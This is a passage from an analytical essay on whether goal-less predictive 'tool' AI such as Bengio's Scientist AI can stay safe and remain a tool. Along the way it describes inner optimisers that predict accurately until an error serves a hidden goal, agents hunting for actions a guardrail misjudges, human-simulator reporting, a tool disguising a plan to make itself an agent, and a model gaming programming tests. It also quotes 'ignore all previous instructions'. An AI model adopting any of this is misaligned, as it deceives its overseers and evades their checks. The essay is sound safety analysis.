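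For *C_bad*, they argue that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is a good reason to expect less steering than from a system rewarded for its effects. But training also favours some networks for reasons its designers do not understand, and a network might develop an internal goal that nobody rewarded. The theorem covers such a network if *C_bad* accounts for it, but does not show how large *C_bad* would then have to be.

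Experiments could more easily show that the two numbers are too large than that they are small enough. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding several would refute a low estimate of *R_shell*, but finding none would prove little if the true share might be one in a billion. Low-loss networks, the kind people would want to use, are also so rare among random networks that ordinary sampling would hardly ever find one.

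Readers who reject the argument about *C_bad* can rely on a simpler result that does not require *C_bad* to be small. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and guarded use of it should become as safe as guarded use of the posterior. This result applies only in the limit of increasing computing power, so it does not cover the imperfect Predictors that developers would have.

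### What the proof takes for granted

The mathematical results are correct given their premises, but much of the safety argument is in the premises.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most *C_bad* × *R_shell* | Proved, given a finite *C_bad* |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Unjustified confidence becomes rare as training continues | Proved, if the Predictor approaches the posterior |
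| *R_shell* and *C_bad* are small | Argued |
| The Predictor gives factual statements their intended meaning | Argued |
| The posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| Nobody has rigged the data or the prior | Assumed |

The claim about meaning matters because the guardrail's questions about future harms are phrased as factual statements. Bengio and colleagues argue that the simplest way for a network to explain millions of claims, measurements and translations is to represent the facts behind them. They accept that a network might also have beliefs it cannot express in words, so the design does not fully solve the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

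The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, which may differ from reality. If the dataset contains nothing about a new virus, even a perfect Predictor could underestimate how dangerous the virus is. The paper excludes such honest mistakes, which result from too little data or computing power. It also excludes misuse. The guardrail would block the question about the toxin, but someone who stole the Predictor could run it without the guardrail.

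The paper also leaves out agentic scaffolds, even though checking agents' actions is one of the main uses Bengio intends. The Predictor would estimate the chance of harm from each action an agent proposed, and the scaffold would block the risky ones. But an agent might search for actions that the Predictor misjudges. If the Predictor wrongly passed one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tried 10,000 independent harmful actions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The theorem covers coordinated errors that arise inside the Predictor, so it doesn't protect against an agent that searches for isolated errors.

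The design may offer some protection against people who try to trick it. The system would receive the words "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote them, and LawZero points out that nobody has trained the Predictor to follow instructions in text. But the theorem does not cover hostile questions or several interacting Predictors.

### Cost, timing and tests

In reply to the objection that a system without goals would be less useful, Bengio and colleagues argue that people or the scaffold can run the experiments, search for the information and use the other software that a capable system needs. A scaffold could search a database and give the results to the Predictor, as long as it counted a search as successful only if it made the answer more accurate. In the cancer project, the Predictor could forecast the result of each experiment while scientists decided which to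 run. This seems adequate for much of science, but less adequate for work that requires thousands of quick decisions.

The design could also be expensive, because it calls for training a Predictor from scratch rather than starting from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could use the same kinds of networks, data and computing as a language model and would keep the same information. But the data must first be converted through contextualisation, and the paper specifies what this step must achieve without providing a finished method.

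Answers could also require a lot of computation. If the Explainer sampled 20 sets of five statements, the Predictor would have to evaluate all 100 statements and then answer the question once for each set, making 120 calculations. A guarded answer needs three such estimates: the answer itself, the chance of harm if the user receives it, and the chance of harm if the user does not. That makes 360 calculations, compared with one for a direct answer. Developers could reduce the computation by using the Explainer only for important questions.

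The design might also arrive too late. Shah and colleagues generally have this doubt about theoretically grounded approaches, and companies already sell agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio started LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. That is very little compared with the budgets of the leading AI companies. Using the Predictor as a guardrail would partly address the problem, because a reliable Predictor would still be useful if other companies built dangerous agents first. But it would have to understand those agents' plans well enough to judge them, so it could not be far behind them in ability.

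The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It cites a 2022 method by Tristan Deleu and colleagues as an early implementation of training towards a posterior. The method learns cause-and-effect diagrams from data. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential for training and testing the main components at scale.

Researchers could test parts of the design with fewer resources. They could ask a Predictor both whether a claim is true and whether a certain person would make it, then check that the answers differ when they should. They could also reword or translate a question and check whether the probability stays the same. Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model on contextualised data to see whether it becomes more honest and reasons more accurately. Good results would support the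 argument about meaning and show that the approach is practical, but they would provide little evidence about whether *C_bad* and *R_shell* are small.

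## Alignment problems that remain inside a tool

A tool with no goals can still have alignment-type problems, because people act on its answers and its developers train it on questions whose answers they can only partly check. Some of these are ordinary reliability problems, which testing reveals and better models reduce. Others get worse as systems become more capable, and they are a greater threat to the claim that people can govern tools without solving alignment.

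### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a website publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 30% or less, depositors leave their money in and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If the forecast is higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 90% chance of failing. A forecast of 20% would be wrong, because the true chance would then be 5%. But forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one to publish.

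Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a lender that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. They define a model as performatively stable if it meets a fixed-point condition:

*θ_s = the θ with the lowest average loss(Z; θ), when Z comes from D(θ_s)*

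Here *θ* is the model's settings, *D(θ)* is the data that result when people act on the predictions of a model with those settings, and the loss measures the model's errors. A stable model is therefore the best predictor of the world that its predictions help to produce. In the bank example, both 5% and 90% are stable.

A stable forecast can still be bad to publish. If the website gave every bank like this one a 90% chance of failing, most of them would fail and its record would look excellent. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can even have far higher prediction error than the best model available.

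The forecast the website ends up with depends on how its developers train the system. If they keep refitting it to the latest results, the final forecast depends on the initial one. A forecast that starts at 20% is followed by few failures and falls to 5%, while one that starts at 40% is followed by many and rises to 90%.

A system that chooses forecasts to get the highest score may be worse. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied scoring rules that reward honesty when a forecast has no influence on events. Under one common rule, an accurate forecast of probability *p* has an expected score of

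*p² + (1 − p)²*

The 5% forecast scores 0.905 and the 90% forecast scores 0.82, so the system would publish 5% and the bank would probably survive. But the 5% forecast scores higher only because it is closer to certainty. If the bank still had a 15% chance of failing when depositors stayed calm, a 15% forecast would score 0.745, and the system would publish 90% and start a bank run.

The system may even score higher with a false forecast. Suppose the chance of failure is 20% plus half of whatever the website publishes. The only accurate forecast is 40%, which has an expected score of 0.52. A forecast of 0% lowers the true chance to 20% and raises the expected score to 0.60. In simulations of similar simple cases, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common. They also proved that when there are two possible outcomes, some scoring rules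 can make the error as small as one likes, although these rules are impractical. No scoring rule can guarantee such small errors with three or more outcomes.

These incentives exist only if training rewards the system for what its forecasts bring about. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes one remedy, a "counterfactual oracle". A random event occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores that answer against what happened. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and it gains nothing by frightening depositors.

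Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was predicting what each company would earn if no forecast were published.

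*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of danger should ideally prove false because people acted on it. But scoring only the hidden forecasts is slow. A website that hid one forecast in 100 would need about 100,000 forecasts to get 1,000 it could score. The method also works only for questions that somebody can settle afterwards. To learn whether a medical treatment works, people would have to test it even when the forecast was hidden.

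Scientist AI deals with the problem outside the trained system. Bengio and colleagues train the Predictor on a fixed dataset, so the correct answer to each question does not depend on what anyone later publishes. The scaffold then asks what would happen if it released a particular forecast *q*, and looks for a value that satisfies

*q = probability that the bank fails, if the scaffold publishes q*

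The scaffold finds that forecasts of 5% and 90% would each prove accurate, and chooses between them by a rule that people have written and can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm. Sometimes every possible forecast would be wrong. Suppose regulators rescued the bank whenever the forecast exceeded 30%, so that forecasts above 30% led to a 5% chance of failure and all others led to a 90% chance. The scaffold could then release the forecast with the smallest error, which would be just over 30%.

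This is a good answer to the technical problem, but whoever writes the rule has real power. Nobody would object to saving the bank. But suppose voters who dislike a third candidate will unite behind whichever of two rivals a forecast puts ahead. Either forecast would be accurate, and deciding which does less harm would require a political judgement. Self-fulfilling forecasts are otherwise mostly a reliability problem, which lenders already have with simple statistical models. The problem depends more on how many people follow a forecast than on how intelligent the forecaster is.

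### Reporting what people would believe

A harder problem is getting a system that can infer much more than its users to report what it has inferred. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a vault that holds a diamond. Developers train a model to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions by the security system. A planning program then searches for actions after which the predicted video still shows the diamond. It might find a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

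To predict the video correctly, the model has to represent the picture and the theft somewhere in its internal activity. The developers would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They could train it to answer on past cases in which people were sure of the truth, but two different ways of answering would fit those cases. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the usual names for them: a "direct translator" reports what the model has inferred about the diamond, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would conclude.

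Suppose the developers have 10,000 labelled cases. If every label is right, both methods get a perfect score. But if thieves fooled the labellers in 20 cases, the human simulator still matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,980. Training would then favour the human simulator. More data of the same kind would not help, because the labels are wrong in exactly the cases where the two methods give different answers.

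Researchers have since found that models often contain information that does not appear in their outputs. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Burns and colleagues found in 2022 that patterns in a model's internal activity can be used to separate true statements from false ones, even without labelled examples. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Simple probes of the models' middle layers could often still recover the right answer.

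These results suggest that the knowledge is present in the model and can be found. But the researchers could tell whether a probe had worked only because they already knew the right answers. Nobody could check a probe this way on a question that only the model can answer. A probe could also pick up what people would believe instead of what is true, because the two are close in most training text.

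Evidence from models' direct answers is also encouraging. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many of a model's responses about the same case to infer the belief that best explained them. For the best models, asking once for a probability recovered more than 90% of the inferred belief's power to predict the model's other responses. Weaker models were less consistent. However, a human simulator could also be consistent, because its stated probability and its other responses could always follow from a person's belief.

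The Predictor's training data at least separate what was observed from what is true. A dataset about the vault could record "the camera showed a diamond" as an observation and treat "the diamond is in the vault" as a separate statement whose probability the Predictor has to infer. The Explainer might generate the explanation "someone has placed a picture in front of the camera", which an inspector could read. Bengio and colleagues add that training penalises explanations whose stated probabilities do not support the conclusion, so a made-up explanation should make the Predictor less accurate.

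They accept that this does not fully solve the problem, but argue that the safety bound does not need a full solution, because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to many coordinated misjudgements of harm. That argument is weaker if one mistake about meaning can cause all of those misjudgements. If the Predictor interpreted "this is safe" as "experts would call this safe", it would misjudge every danger that experts overlook. Tests on familiar dangers would not show which meaning the Predictor used, because both give the same answer wherever experts are right.

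This problem grows as systems become more capable. The difference between the two ways of answering hardly matters when users can check nearly everything a system infers. It matters most when the system reaches conclusions that people cannot reach themselves, which is also when they would most like to rely on it.

### Goals that nobody trained for

Training a system to predict might also produce a part of it that pursues goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes the general argument. Training searches for a network that does well on a task, and if the task is varied, a network that can search for good options may do better than one that relies on memorised rules. But training checks only the results, so the network's search may have a different goal from the training process. The paper compares this to evolution, which favoured people who had many surviving children,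 but produced people who want food, company and sex, and who often use contraception.

A predictor in particular may develop such a search because it can make forecasts more accurate. Looking for good moves helps it forecast a strong chess player's next move, and working out what would increase a company's profit helps it forecast what the company will do. This planning is harmless while the network uses it only to model others. The danger is that the network might also use it to choose its own answers for their effects.

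An inner optimiser with a lasting goal could be hard to detect. If it represented that training would change it after a bad prediction, it would have a reason to predict accurately until an inaccurate prediction could advance its goal. Its score would therefore be almost the same as an honest predictor's.

The evidence so far is indirect. Arghal and colleagues' probes recovered plans several moves long from a language model navigating a maze, so networks can represent plans. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which language models deceived people, recognised tests or resisted being shut down. These experiments show that developers can end up with behaviour they did not intend and did not notice until somebody looked for it. But developers had trained most of these models on human writing and then rewarded them for answers people liked. Either step could explain the behaviour, so the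 experiments do not show that training for prediction alone would produce a goal.

The 2026 paper's reply is that it makes little difference whether an inner optimiser or an ordinary flaw causes a Predictor to misjudge harms. Its argument that dangerous Predictors are rare is meant to cover any coordinated pattern of such misjudgements. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

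But an inner optimiser could coordinate thousands of errors at once. Suppose a network already contains planning machinery for predicting people. Nobody knows how many changes it would take to redirect that machinery towards the network's own answers, but if it took 30 yes-or-no changes, each with a 50% chance of occurring, about one such network in a billion (2^30) would have them all. That is rare, but far more likely than 10,000 independent errors, which have a chance of one in 10^20,000.

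The loss may not reveal such a network either. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of training questions to be about harm, so that errors on them raise the loss. But if that share were 1% and an inner optimiser answered one in 10,000 of them falsely, only one training question in a million would get a false answer. A lack of memory also gives limited protection, because the same network would calculate the same plan each time, and a question may include a record of earlier questions.

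Consequence-invariant training should still make an inner optimiser less likely, but nobody knows whether it makes one unlikely enough. The risk probably grows with capability, because more capable predictors need better models of planning. Passing more tests is only weak evidence that a system has no inner optimiser, since an inner optimiser might have a reason to pass them.

### Answers that steer their readers

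A tool's answers can also change what people believe or choose, even through wording alone. A patient who reads that nine in ten people survive an operation may decide differently from one who reads that one in ten die, although both statements are true. If developers reward answers for the choices people then make, as with the adviser in Drexler's funding example, the system learns to use such effects.

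AI systems can persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared them with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for a charity. Their advantage came from supplying more information quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

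AI models can be persuasive without being accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

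People had agreed to take part in those conversations, and in ordinary use they may never raise the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use with 3,160 American voters. After four weeks getting used to a chatbot, some participants spent eight weeks with a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), but only when the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used the normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

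| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |

The one-point shift could easily be due to chance, although the three-question scale gives some evidence of a small effect. One reason the effect was small is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic of basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to prompt it. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Among people who encountered the arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect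 in the open group.

Participants in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, which is bad for its provider. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect such a campaign by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. They instructed their chatbot only through a prompt and told it to be restrained. A company that trained a model to persuade, or pushed harder, might have more effect, and even a one-point shift could decide a close election.

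This is good evidence that quietly changing a chatbot's instructions is a weak way to move public opinion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly observes that strong results in studies have not led to visible persuasion in the real world. The evidence is less reassuring about AI advisers. A minister who asks a system which of two policies to adopt has already raised the subject and will probably read a long answer with care, so covert steering would have an opportunity that the chatbot usually lacked.

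The researchers told the chatbot to persuade, so the experiment tests misuse by an operator, not whether a tool would steer people without instructions. Unintended steering would come from training, for example if people rated agreeable answers more highly. Developers can reduce it by not rewarding answers for their effects on readers.

People can also limit what the system can say. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle that must choose from a short list of answers people consider safe, such as yes or no. The Predictor's basic output, a single probability, leaves similarly little room for persuasive wording. But a minister would want reasons as well as a number, and whoever or whatever selects those reasons can influence the decision even if they are all true. More capable systems are more persuasive, but the harm this does depends heavily on how people use the system and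 whether anyone else checks its advice.

### Checking the answer instead of trusting the system

These problems don't matter for some questions, because people can check the answer without knowing how the system produced it. The strongest example is a mathematical proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, and published the result as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

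The checking program should reject a false proof, even one meant to deceive, so nobody has to read the proof line by line or work out whether the system that wrote it has goals. People still have to confirm that the proved statement is the one they wanted, since a valid proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. They also have to trust the checking program. A system with a reason to cheat might look for a bug in it, so it helps to have several checkers written by different people. Both tasks take far less work than examining the proof or the model.

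A checker verifies only what its users ask it to check. It would certify a correct method for breaking a widely used cipher just as it would any other theorem, so use controls are still needed.

Biological designs are harder. If a system proposes a protein that should block a virus, a laboratory can make some and measure whether it binds to its target. No laboratory test can establish that it is harmless in people. Suppose it causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one such case:

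*1 − 0.9999^3,000 ≈ 26%*

Drug companies already face the risk that a drug they design will pass its trials and later prove harmful, so for an honest system this is an ordinary reliability problem. Careful monitoring after approval can catch rare reactions. The problem becomes one of alignment if something in the system favours designs that pass the tests over designs that are safe. A harm that appeared only after the trial ended would then be more likely than by chance, and a larger trial of the same length would not find it.

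There may be no way to check a policy forecast. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that a new tax will reduce unemployment within ten years. Ten years later, nobody can observe what would have happened without the tax, and even if they could, one result would neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 70%. A government could detect ordinary overconfidence by collecting hundreds of the system's shorter-term forecasts and checking whether the events it called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

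Checking the system's record would not reveal a human simulator, which can do well on every question people can settle, or an inner optimiser whose goal is served by accuracy until the stakes are high. A second AI system with similar training might share the fault. The government can rely less on the system by trying the tax in one region first or by choosing a policy that is easy to reverse. If it has to act on the ten-year forecast, it needs a reason to trust how the system was built as well as its record.

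## Whether tools stay tools

Even a tool without these faults stays a tool only if people keep it from becoming an agent. Three separate arguments suggest that they will not. The economic argument is that customers prefer agents because they save the cost and delay of a human step. The learning argument is that a system that chooses its own data and actions becomes more capable than one that does not. The planning argument is that the best plan a good enough planner produces may be to turn the planner into an agent.

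### The delay of a human step

The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, bases the economic argument on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a person's step takes a share *h* of the total time, and the machine's part becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

*1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)*

This factor cannot exceed 1/*h*, however fast the machine becomes. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing an automated trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, so better software could at most double the trading speed. That limit would be a crippling disadvantage against rivals with no human in the loop.

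As a tool improves, its owner gains more by removing the person who approves its output. Suppose an insurer's program takes eight minutes to assess a claim, and an employee takes two minutes to approve the result. Removing the employee would cut the total from ten minutes to eight, which may not be worth the risk. A new program that is 100 times as fast would take about five seconds, so the employee would account for nearly all of the total time. Removing the employee would then make the process 26 times as fast.

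People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mainly picked from moves suggested by several programs. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare opening moves. A person who can no longer tell a good suggestion from a bad one is not much of a safety check either.

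Customers also tend to want a result rather than advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, would often rather be driven there. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that AI companies are deliberately building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them.

The economic argument is much weaker where most of the delay comes from something other than human decisions. If a drug takes ten years to develop and people make 20 decisions along the way, each taking a week, automating all of them would save 20 of about 520 weeks, or less than 4% of the time. One bad decision could waste far more time than that. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The argument therefore gives good reason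 to expect agents in trading, programming and customer service, but it does not show that they will replace tools everywhere.

### Learning by acting

Gwern's learning argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as faster. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to within 0.1 milligrams, the dose between 0 and 100 milligrams at which a compound becomes toxic to cells. A program that learns from a fixed set of experiments needs about 1,000 evenly spaced doses, but one that chooses each dose after seeing the previous result needs only ten. It tests the middle of the remaining range each time, which halves the range, and ten halvings are enough because 2^10 is 1,024.

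Some skills may be almost impossible to learn without acting. A large set of random robot-arm movements might not contain a single successful grip, so a program that only studied those movements would have no success to learn from. A robot that tries its best guess and then improves on it can learn to grip. Gwern also cites DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level, partly because it explored positions that never came up in the human games.

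Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can perform like a tool by only answering questions, and it can act whenever acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and enough time to benefit from exploring. The proof doesn't show how large the advantage is. If the best agent were 1% better at diagnosing disease than the best tool, a hospital might reasonably choose the tool.

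Much of what Gwern calls action can also be done without goals in the world. He includes attention mechanisms, which let a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input, and programs that choose which images to train on. The dose-finding program could follow the fixed rule "test the middle of the range", and a scaffold around Bengio's Predictor could choose experiments in a similar way. Developers can therefore get some of the benefits of choosing data without building a system that pursues outcomes.

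That separation is harder to maintain if a system's experiments change what it is trying to predict. A shop could let its sales-forecasting program set prices to learn how customers respond. If the shop rewarded only accuracy, the program could set prices so high that nobody bought anything, then correctly forecast zero sales. Gwern repeats Bostrom's statement of the same concern about oracles, that controlling the world can make questions about it easier to answer.

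Training may also make systems more agent-like without anyone asking for it. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that longer tasks require more initiative, so models trained to finish them become more driven. It cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, though neither Anthropic nor its customers wanted this. The example shows that training can reward shortcuts, but taking a shortcut on a test is weak evidence that a model has a lasting goal.

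### A large predictor and a thin layer of agency

The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a different view of where an agent's abilities come from in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). He compares a language model to a forklift, which has no aims but lets its driver lift more than a champion strongwoman. The model can likewise add intelligence to any person or other AI that uses it.

Barak estimated that 99.9% of the computing used to train a system like GPT-3.5 went into teaching it to predict text, and the rest into turning the predictor into a useful chatbot. He thinks prediction will continue to make up most of the training because it can use an enormous amount of existing data. A developer cannot run trillions of training steps if the system has to act in the world and wait for a reward each time.

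If Barak is right, the learning argument explains less than Gwern suggests, because an agent gets most of its intelligence from a tool. But the 99.9% figure is out of date, because developers have since put much more of their computing into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

Barak accepts that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that tools alone may not bring the same economic benefits. He concludes that many agents with different aims could share the same kind of predictor, which makes a world of competing agents more likely than one dominated by a single system. He adds that such a world might not be safer.

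A thin layer of agency is also cheap to add. If a predictor cost $100 million to train and the agent layer took 0.1% as much computing, the layer would cost about $100,000. Often no training is necessary at all, because a scaffold can supply the goal and the actions:

```
notes = goal
repeat until the goal is met or the money runs out:
    action = model("What should be done next?", notes)
    result = execute(action)
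    notes = notes + action + result
```

If an order for mosquito nets fails, the next question includes a report of the failure, and the model can suggest another supplier. A weak model will repeat its mistakes or lose track of the goal. But once a model is good enough, anyone who can call it from a program can make an agent of this kind in an afternoon.

### When the best plan is an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a very capable tool could find would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. His reason is that the best plan makes good use of everything the user controls, including the AI itself.

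Karnofsky's planner, applied to malaria, shows how this could happen. Its best plan was spraying insecticide, with a score of 0.90. Suppose it also considered the plan "connect this program to the purchasing system and let it respond to each outbreak", and forecast that this would prevent 95% of cases. It would report that plan first without needing to want anything, because its loop keeps whichever plan has the highest score.

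A commenter objected that a program able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be an agent, and that the argument therefore assumes its conclusion. Armstrong replied that the program could just be ranking plans, with "use this piece of software as an agent" at the top. That is a good answer for the malaria planner.

But Armstrong also suggests that a tool might disguise such a plan. Somebody would protest if the program openly proposed that people give it resources and make it an agent, but nobody would protest until it was too late if it called the same plan "How to give everyone a hug and a pony". The disguised version gets a higher score only if the program takes into account how people will react to the description. A program that does this already chooses its words for their effects, so the objection succeeds in this case.

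Even the undisguised plan works only if somebody accepts it. An official who reads "put this program in charge of purchasing" can refuse, and the planning argument gives no reason why the official would agree. The economic argument gives one, if the program is faster and cheaper than the staff. The planning argument also applies only to programs that can consider a wide range of plans, including plans about themselves. Armstrong pointed out that a program told to suggest a plan and then stop could still suggest one that turns it into an agent. This is true of a general planner, but a route planner can only return routes. As one commenter observed, Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells.

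Commenters also listed hammers, digital watches, repair manuals and compilers, none of which became agents. Most software has remained passive for decades, which is good evidence that complexity alone does not turn a tool into an agent. But a language model, unlike a repair manual, can already do much of the work it describes, so its owner can choose to give it a goal and a budget and let it act.

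One commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more agent-like when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Tools are more likely to become agents in this gradual way than through a single plan that puts a program in charge. For example, a company might let a model read its calendar, then draft invitations, and later send them without approval.

### From reading to acting

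The best evidence of this shift comes from the plug-ins that connect AI agents to other software. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 plug-ins published between November 2024 and February 2026, all of which use the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for such connections. Stein calls them tools, meaning equipment an agent can use. Some only let an agent read things, such as a database or a web page. Others help it reason, for instance by running a calculation. "Action" plug-ins let it change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money.

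| | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action plug-ins, share of downloads | 27% | 65% |
| Action plug-ins from registered companies, share of those companies' downloads | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose plug-ins, share of downloads | 41% | 50% |

The growth of general-purpose plug-ins drove most of the move towards action. These plug-ins can control a web browser or a whole computer, whereas a narrow one might only send a particular cryptocurrency. The number of servers (packages of plug-ins) that can make payments also rose, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Agents are also helping to build the tools that expand what they can do. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

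These figures measure downloads, and a developer may download a plug-in without using it. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and about 90% of downloads were for software development and other IT work. A language model judged whether each plug-in reads, reasons or acts, though human experts agreed with 81% of its decisions. The study also covers only software made for agents, so it cannot show what share of all AI use involves agents. It does show that developers who connect models to other software increasingly let the models change things.

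A plug-in that can act does not always act autonomously, because, as Stein stresses, autonomy depends on how somebody configures the whole system. Stein cites one survey in which 68% of organisations using agents allowed them at most ten steps before a person intervened. Many organisations have therefore moved only part of the way from tools to autonomous agents.

### Agents that finish whole jobs

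The economic argument depends on agents being good enough to replace people. The Remote Labor Index tests this with real freelance projects, such as making an animated advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work on the same brief. An agent's score is the share of projects on which they judge its work to be at least as good.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent matched a professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 that November.

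Part of the rise came from better scaffolds. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety put each model in a standard coding agent that could also see a screen, click and type. The model had a computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent then criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The researchers found that this loop improved the results, so a company that owns a good model can get more from it by building a better agent around it.

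The index also gives a reason to keep people involved. GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's models, used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. An automated judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, partly because the automated judge could not operate the design software well enough to catch such faults. A client who relied on another AI to check the work could easily have paid for a faulty design.

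Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task. The best, Fable 5.2, averaged 82% against that standard. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These results are compatible with the index, because an agent can be good enough to produce a logo for a client but not to take over a researcher's job.

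Neither test compares an agent with a person who uses the same model as a tool. If a designer working with Fable 5.2 produced better advertisements than Fable 5.2 alone, some clients would pay for the designer. The freelance projects are bounded tasks of the kind Drexler describes, with a brief and a finished product. A company can buy such work without giving an AI a lasting goal. Still, the rapid rise in scores removes one of the main reasons for keeping people in the loop, which was that agents could not do the work.

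### Limiting the combination

If the market favours agents, keeping tools as tools will require rules. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes prohibiting systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence until their developers can guarantee that they are safe. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. The last row of the table applies his scheme to a scaffold.

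| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding program | Yes | No | No |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes |
| Advanced model that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same model in a scaffold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

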